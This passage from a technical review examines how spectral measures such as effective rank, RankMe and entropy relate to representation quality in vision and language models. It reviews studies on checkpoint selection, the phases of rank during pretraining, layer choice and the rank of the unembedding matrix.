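- M_intra measures the size of the clusters. For each cluster, one centres its N features, adds up their singular values and divides by √(N − 1), then averages over clusters.
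- M_dim is the effective rank of patch features taken from different images, computed with RankMe's formula.
- λ puts M_dim on the same scale as the other terms. It is the standard deviation of M_inter − M_intra over all checkpoints, divided by that of M_dim.

The measure therefore rises when the data as a whole vary over many directions, and falls when the points within a cluster do. A cluster with a total variance of 1 has a size of 1 if it lies along a line and 10 if it spreads evenly over 100 directions. Because λ depends on all the checkpoints, this form of the estimator is better suited to choosing a checkpoint after training than to detecting problems during training.

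The theory behind M_intra and M_inter is that a nearest-centre classifier makes few errors if classes are small compared with the distances between them. The argument for M_dim is looser. Dai and colleagues prove that a bound on the error shrinks as the number of feature dimensions grows, provided that the class centres also move far enough apart. But the number of dimensions is fixed during a training run, while the effective rank changes.

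The next table gives the average Kendall's τ between each measure and segmentation performance over the checkpoints of a run.

| Measure | Image features | Patch features |
|---|---|---|
| α-ReQ | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| RankMe | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| LiDAR | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| Structure estimator | not given | 0.57 |

With a τ of 0.57, the estimator orders about 78% of checkpoint pairs correctly, compared with 62% for RankMe on patch features. Separability alone reaches a τ of 0.39, so both parts of the estimator contribute. For DINO, however, τ was between 0.00 and 0.15 on three of the four data sets. On depth estimation, which predicts distances rather than classes, τ averaged about 0.35 over seven methods.

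To choose checkpoints, Dai and colleagues look for local peaks of the estimator and keep up to three with the highest values. This raised mIoU by an average of 3.0 points over the last checkpoint. Choosing with labels raised it by 3.6 points but took about a hundred times as much computation, and choosing by the training loss lowered mIoU by 1.0 point. A few methods account for much of the average gain. For MoCo v3, a contrastive method, mIoU on one data set rose from 5.9 to 42.0. In half of the 64 combinations of method and data set, the gain was 0.7 points or less.

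The estimator's components also help explain what went wrong. In MoCo v3, the patch features lost dimensions. In DINO, the distances between clusters shrank faster than the clusters themselves, so the classes became harder to separate. Dai and colleagues then added components of the estimator to the training loss. For MoCo v3, rewarding effective rank alone raised mIoU from 49.1 to 52.3, while rewarding separability alone made the network collapse. For DINO, rewarding separability gained 0.8 points, and rewarding effective rank gained only 0.3.

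The remedy in *DINOv3* uses the Gram matrix of the patches in an image. The extra loss term is

‖XXᵀ − X₀X₀ᵀ‖²,

where X holds the current patch features, scaled to length 1, and X₀ those from an earlier checkpoint with good segmentation. Dense performance improved markedly within 10,000 steps. Matching only the eigenvalues would not be enough, because shuffling the patches leaves them unchanged. In a comparison on a smaller network, *CODI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with its own loss, which also trains a network to match another's features, scored 1.2 points higher than this method.

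## Spectral measures in language models

Language models can train without human labels because the text itself contains the correct next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's weights so that, given the start of a text, it assigns a higher probability to the token that follows. Next-token prediction is therefore a self-supervised method, although it uses neither altered views nor a projector. The unembedding matrix turns the last layer's features directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

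A network produces a feature vector for every token at every layer, so one has to choose which vectors form the rows of the feature matrix. One option is to use the last token of each of many texts, since in models that process text from left to right, only the last token's features can depend on the whole text. Another is to use all the tokens of a single prompt. Skean and colleagues call the spectral entropy of that matrix prompt entropy. They also compute a dataset entropy, where each row is the average of one prompt's token vectors.

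Prompt entropy measures the spread of token vectors within a prompt, while dataset entropy measures the spread of average vectors across prompts, so either can be high when the other is zero. If a network gives all the tokens of a prompt the same vector but gives different prompts orthogonal vectors, prompt entropy is zero and dataset entropy is as high as it can be. If every prompt instead produces the same widely scattered set of token vectors, prompt entropy is high but dataset entropy is zero, because all the averages are the same.

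### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues followed the saved checkpoints of two families of open models, Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo-2 from the Allen Institute for AI. At each checkpoint they took the last layer's features for the last token of 15,000 web texts and computed the effective rank from eigenvalues. The training loss fell almost steadily, but the rank went through three phases:

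- While the learning rate was still warming up, the features collapsed onto a few directions. An early OLMo-2 checkpoint produced repetitive text that ignored the context.
- The effective rank then grew two- to threefold.
- Finally the variance concentrated in the leading directions again, and the rank fell.

The pattern appeared in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in both OLMo-2 models, and at intermediate layers. The larger OLMo-2 model, with 7 billion parameters, may have gone through further expansions and contractions late in training.

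To connect the phases with abilities, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a lookup model, which finds the longest ending of the current context that appears in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, that ending was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases, so agreement with the lookup model shows how well a network reproduces the statistics of short phrases. This agreement peaked late in the expansion and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose during both the expansion and the contraction, while most of the improvement on TriviaQA came during the contraction.

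Keeping the checkpoint with the highest effective rank would therefore have missed most of the gain on TriviaQA. Across the checkpoints of six models, the correlation of SciQ accuracy ranged from −0.62 to −0.89 with effective rank, and from 0.54 to 0.84 with the decay exponent α. More accurate checkpoints thus tended to have steeper spectra, the opposite of what RankMe's rule assumes. As in vision, though, correlations within a training run are weak evidence. They also depend on which checkpoints are included, because rank rises with accuracy during the expansion but falls as accuracy rises during the contraction.

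### Why the rank might contract

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear model with a classifier on top. The phases appeared only when some classes were more common than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, many more than the number of feature dimensions.

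In the small model, the common classes separate first and then spread out, which raises the rank. The rare classes come last, when no free dimensions remain, so the network encodes them along existing directions, mainly the dominant one, and the rank falls. This contraction disappeared when the classes were equally common or the model had enough dimensions. With a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy, the rank rose and levelled off.

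Under simplifying assumptions, the k-th singular value of the feature matrix changes at the rate

dσₖ/dt = η gₖ σₖ,

where η is the learning rate and gₖ depends on how strongly the remaining prediction errors push along direction k. Large singular values therefore tend to grow faster. This alone does not lower the rank, however, because an equal gₖ in every direction only rescales the features. For the rank to fall, the errors must also push harder along the leading directions than along the others. Methods such as VICReg have no vocabulary of unequally common classes, so this model gives no reason to expect a contraction in them.

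### Removing the leading directions

Li and colleagues also tested which directions matter for a trained model's accuracy. In the last layer's features, they either removed the 10 or 50 directions with the most variance or kept only those, then measured accuracy on SciQ. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives about 0.25.

| Model | All directions | Without top 10 | Without top 50 | Only top 10 | Only top 50 |
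|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.835 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Removing the leading directions never changed accuracy by more than about a point, while keeping only the top ten left the models below chance. Measures that depend mainly on the largest eigenvalue are therefore a poor guide to accuracy on this task, because removing the leading directions can change them greatly while accuracy barely changes. Suppose a model has 4,096 features and its i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i. The top ten directions then hold about a third of the variance. Removing them raises the stable rank from 8.9 to 65.6 and the effective rank computed from eigenvalues from 431 to 1,238, but it raises RankMe, which is computed from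 singular values, only from 3,139 to 3,355.

The test shows only that the useful information lies outside the top 50 directions or is spread across many, which doesn't establish that RankMe is a good guide. The test also didn't include a comparison with removing ten random directions, which might be just as harmless when thousands remain. SciQ can miss a direction's importance, because a direction that shifts the scores of all four answers equally doesn't change which one scores highest, though it could still matter when the model writes text.

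### After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Training continues after pretraining, and the later stages change the rank in different directions. Li and colleagues measured it in Tülu 3.1, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters that went through three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, raised the effective rank.
- Direct preference optimisation, which makes the answer people preferred more probable relative to a rejected one, raised it further.
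- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, lowered it.

They relate the rise in the preference stage to contrastive learning. The loss for a pair of answers is

−ln(e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ measure how much more probable training has made the preferred and the rejected answer. This has the form of a contrastive loss with a single negative example. But SimCLR's loss compares embeddings, whereas this one compares the probabilities of whole answers, so the resemblance does not explain why the features spread out.

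Whether the lower rank after reinforcement learning is an improvement depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. On competition maths problems, the model after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning solved more problems than its starting point when both had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when both had 256, which suggests that its attempts were less varied.

A higher rank before fine-tuning was not clearly better either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on a set of dialogues. Later checkpoints had a higher rank and fitted held-out dialogues better, but their win rate fell from 14% to 9% in a general chat test against versions fine-tuned on a different set of instructions. Later checkpoints had also seen more text, so rank may not be the cause. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

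### Entropy from layer to layer

Someone who uses a finished language model to represent text can choose which layer to use, though not which checkpoint. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) tested every layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. For Pythia 410M, the last layer scored 49.8% on average, and the best layer for each task averaged 53.3%. For Mamba 130M, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, the scores were 46.9% and 50.9%. These gaps somewhat overstate the benefit of choosing a layer, because picking the best one after seeing the scores also favors layers that scored well by chance.

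In *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues found that Pythia's prompt entropy dips in the middle layers, more so in larger models. In BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, entropy stays high throughout, and Mamba has a flatter curve than Pythia. In Pythia 410M, layers with lower prompt entropy did better on the 32 tasks. In BERT, dataset entropy and LiDAR were most strongly related to performance. As with α in vision networks, comparing layers of one network is a weak test because depth affects both the measure and the performance.

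High prompt entropy can also come from noise. When Skean and colleagues replaced words with random tokens, entropy rose, especially in the first layers. When they repeated tokens, entropy fell in the middle layers.

The choice of feature matrix can also change how a representation's spectrum appears to develop during training. In Pythia's middle layers, prompt entropy fell steadily during training, whereas Li and colleagues found a long rise in rank across texts, including at intermediate layers. Both can be true if tokens within a text become more alike while different texts move apart.

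The 2024 paper also relates entropy to accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For Llama 3 8B, the correlation was −0.43 from the second layer onwards. Mamba2 8B showed no such correlation, which the paper links to weaker compression in its middle layers. But Mamba2 scored only 26.8%, where guessing gives 25%, so it showed hardly any ability that entropy could correlate with.

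### The quality of the power-law fit

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, propose a way to choose a layer without labels. They add up four scores for each layer and pick the layer with the highest total. The scores reward:

- a poor power-law fit, as measured by r²
- a high effective rank
- a low condition number together with a high intrinsic dimension
- a position about 80% of the way through the network

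The main test covers 12 encoders trained to predict hidden words or on similar tasks, with 383 combinations of model, data set, probe and other settings. Choosing layers by the combined score gave results 1.20 points better than the last layer on average, while the best possible choice would have gained 3.00 points. Choosing by effective rank alone gained 0.45 points. Choosing by participation ratio or stable rank did worse than using the last layer, by 0.71 and 0.73 points respectively.

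Without the term for the power-law fit, the gain fell from 1.20 to 0.72 points, so the fit carries some information. Neither the ablation nor the main comparison of single measures uses α, so these results don't support Batra and colleagues' conclusion that the fit predicts layer quality better than the distance of α from 1. The formula rewards a high fitting error, although an appendix table describes the term as rewarding a low one.

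The spectral properties of the best layer depend on the task. For classification, the best layer had, on average, a higher effective rank and a somewhat worse power-law fit than the last layer, whereas for judging how similar two sentences are, it had a lower effective rank and a better fit. A rule that always rewards high effective rank and poor fit would therefore tend to favor the wrong layers for sentence similarity.

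The results provide little evidence about models trained on next-word prediction. For four such models, tested only on multiple-choice questions, the combined score gained just 0.11 points over the last layer.

### The rank of the unembedding matrix

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, studied the spectrum of the unembedding matrix, which consists of weights, not features. It has one row for each of the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary, and its effective rank can be computed without any text. Its spectrum can differ from that of the features. For example, a model whose features all lie along one line could still have an unembedding matrix of full rank.

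Earlier work on the Pythia models linked a low rank of this matrix to poor performance. To test the link, Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting those for the vocabulary) and varied the training settings. The table gives the Spearman correlation between effective rank and loss on held-out text. A negative value means that models with a higher rank tended to have a lower (better) loss.

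| Adjustment | Unembedding matrix | Last-layer features |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | 0.77 |
| Size and amount of text, linear fit | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Size and amount of text, scaling law | −0.72 | 0.73 |
| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

The unadjusted correlations are strong but have opposite signs, so the rank of one matrix can't be used as a substitute for the rank of the other. Both correlations are nearly zero after adjusting for all the training settings, although another table in the paper gives −0.26 instead of −0.13 for the unembedding matrix. As with width in vision networks, much of the apparent predictive power comes from settings the user already knows.

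The experiments with individual settings show how this happens. Larger batches raised the rank of the unembedding matrix, but the loss fell and then rose as batches grew. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, but the smallest models did best with weak decay. Keeping the learning rate higher at the end of training raised both the rank and the loss. Models trained on more text had a higher rank and a lower loss, but those runs also used larger batches, which raise the rank by themselves.

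The relation is loose across individual models. 28-million-parameter models with nearly the same loss had effective ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum. The relation may be closer in larger models. At 75 million parameters, the correlation was still −0.48 after adjustment. This was the only significant result among the six sizes, but each size had only 18 models.

Late in training, the loss of Pythia 14M gets worse just as the rank of its unembedding matrix drops sharply. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a near copy of this model with a different arrangement of attention, and neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. Another version, trained on less text with small batches, reached a low rank without its loss getting worse, so low rank alone doesn't explain Pythia's decline.

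The measure was more useful as a warning about quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. Some of the smallest models had a good loss despite an extremely low rank, but got much worse after quantisation.

Kulkarni and colleagues describe Li and colleagues' result backwards. They associate low rank with memorising phrases and high rank with generalisation, whereas Li and colleagues found memorisation during the expansion and most of the later gains during the contraction.

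### Where the sign changes

Higher entropy is sometimes better in language models. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (Goel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studies speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them together. The draft model receives features from a few of the large model's layers. For Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, choosing three layers with high combined entropy increased the number of accepted tokens by 1.6 to 2.2% over the usual choice of one early, one middle and one late layer. The three layers with the lowest combined entropy did worst.

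The gain is small, and the low-entropy set consisted of the first two layers and the last one, so depth may explain part of its poor result. The entropies are also tiny, at 0.044 for the last layer alone and 0.627 for the chosen set (effective ranks of 1.04 and 1.87). Goel and colleagues averaged features over many blocks of text, and their entropy formula does not centre them, so the entropy may mostly reflect how strongly the average feature vector dominates.

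Boukhari's comparison of two small text encoders shows a weak relation in the other direction. Adding the task of predicting internal features raised both effective rank and stable rank on four of five data sets. (The paper reports increases on all five, but its table shows a decrease on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning.) Linear-probe results are available for four of the data sets. On the three where stable rank rose, the probe score fell slightly, by at most 1.1 points. On MRPC, where stable rank fell from 11.3 to 8.2, the score rose from 59.8 to 63.1. This reversal could be chance, because the comparison involves only one encoder of each kind, and the ranks were computed from the maximum of each feature over a text's tokens while the probes used the average. Either way, the results don't support choosing the encoder with the higher stable rank.

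Some of the difference from vision seems to come from the training task rather than from text itself. Skean and colleagues examined five vision transformers. Accuracy rose towards the last layers in the four that were not trained to predict the next part of an image, including DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder. The fifth, AIM, predicts each image patch from the ones before it. Like Pythia, it had an entropy dip in the middle layers and its highest accuracy there. If this holds more widely, a rule that picks the highest rank in VICReg runs may fail for a next-patch predictor trained on the same photographs. Using such a rule on a new training task would first require some labelled results to find out whether higher or lower rank is better.
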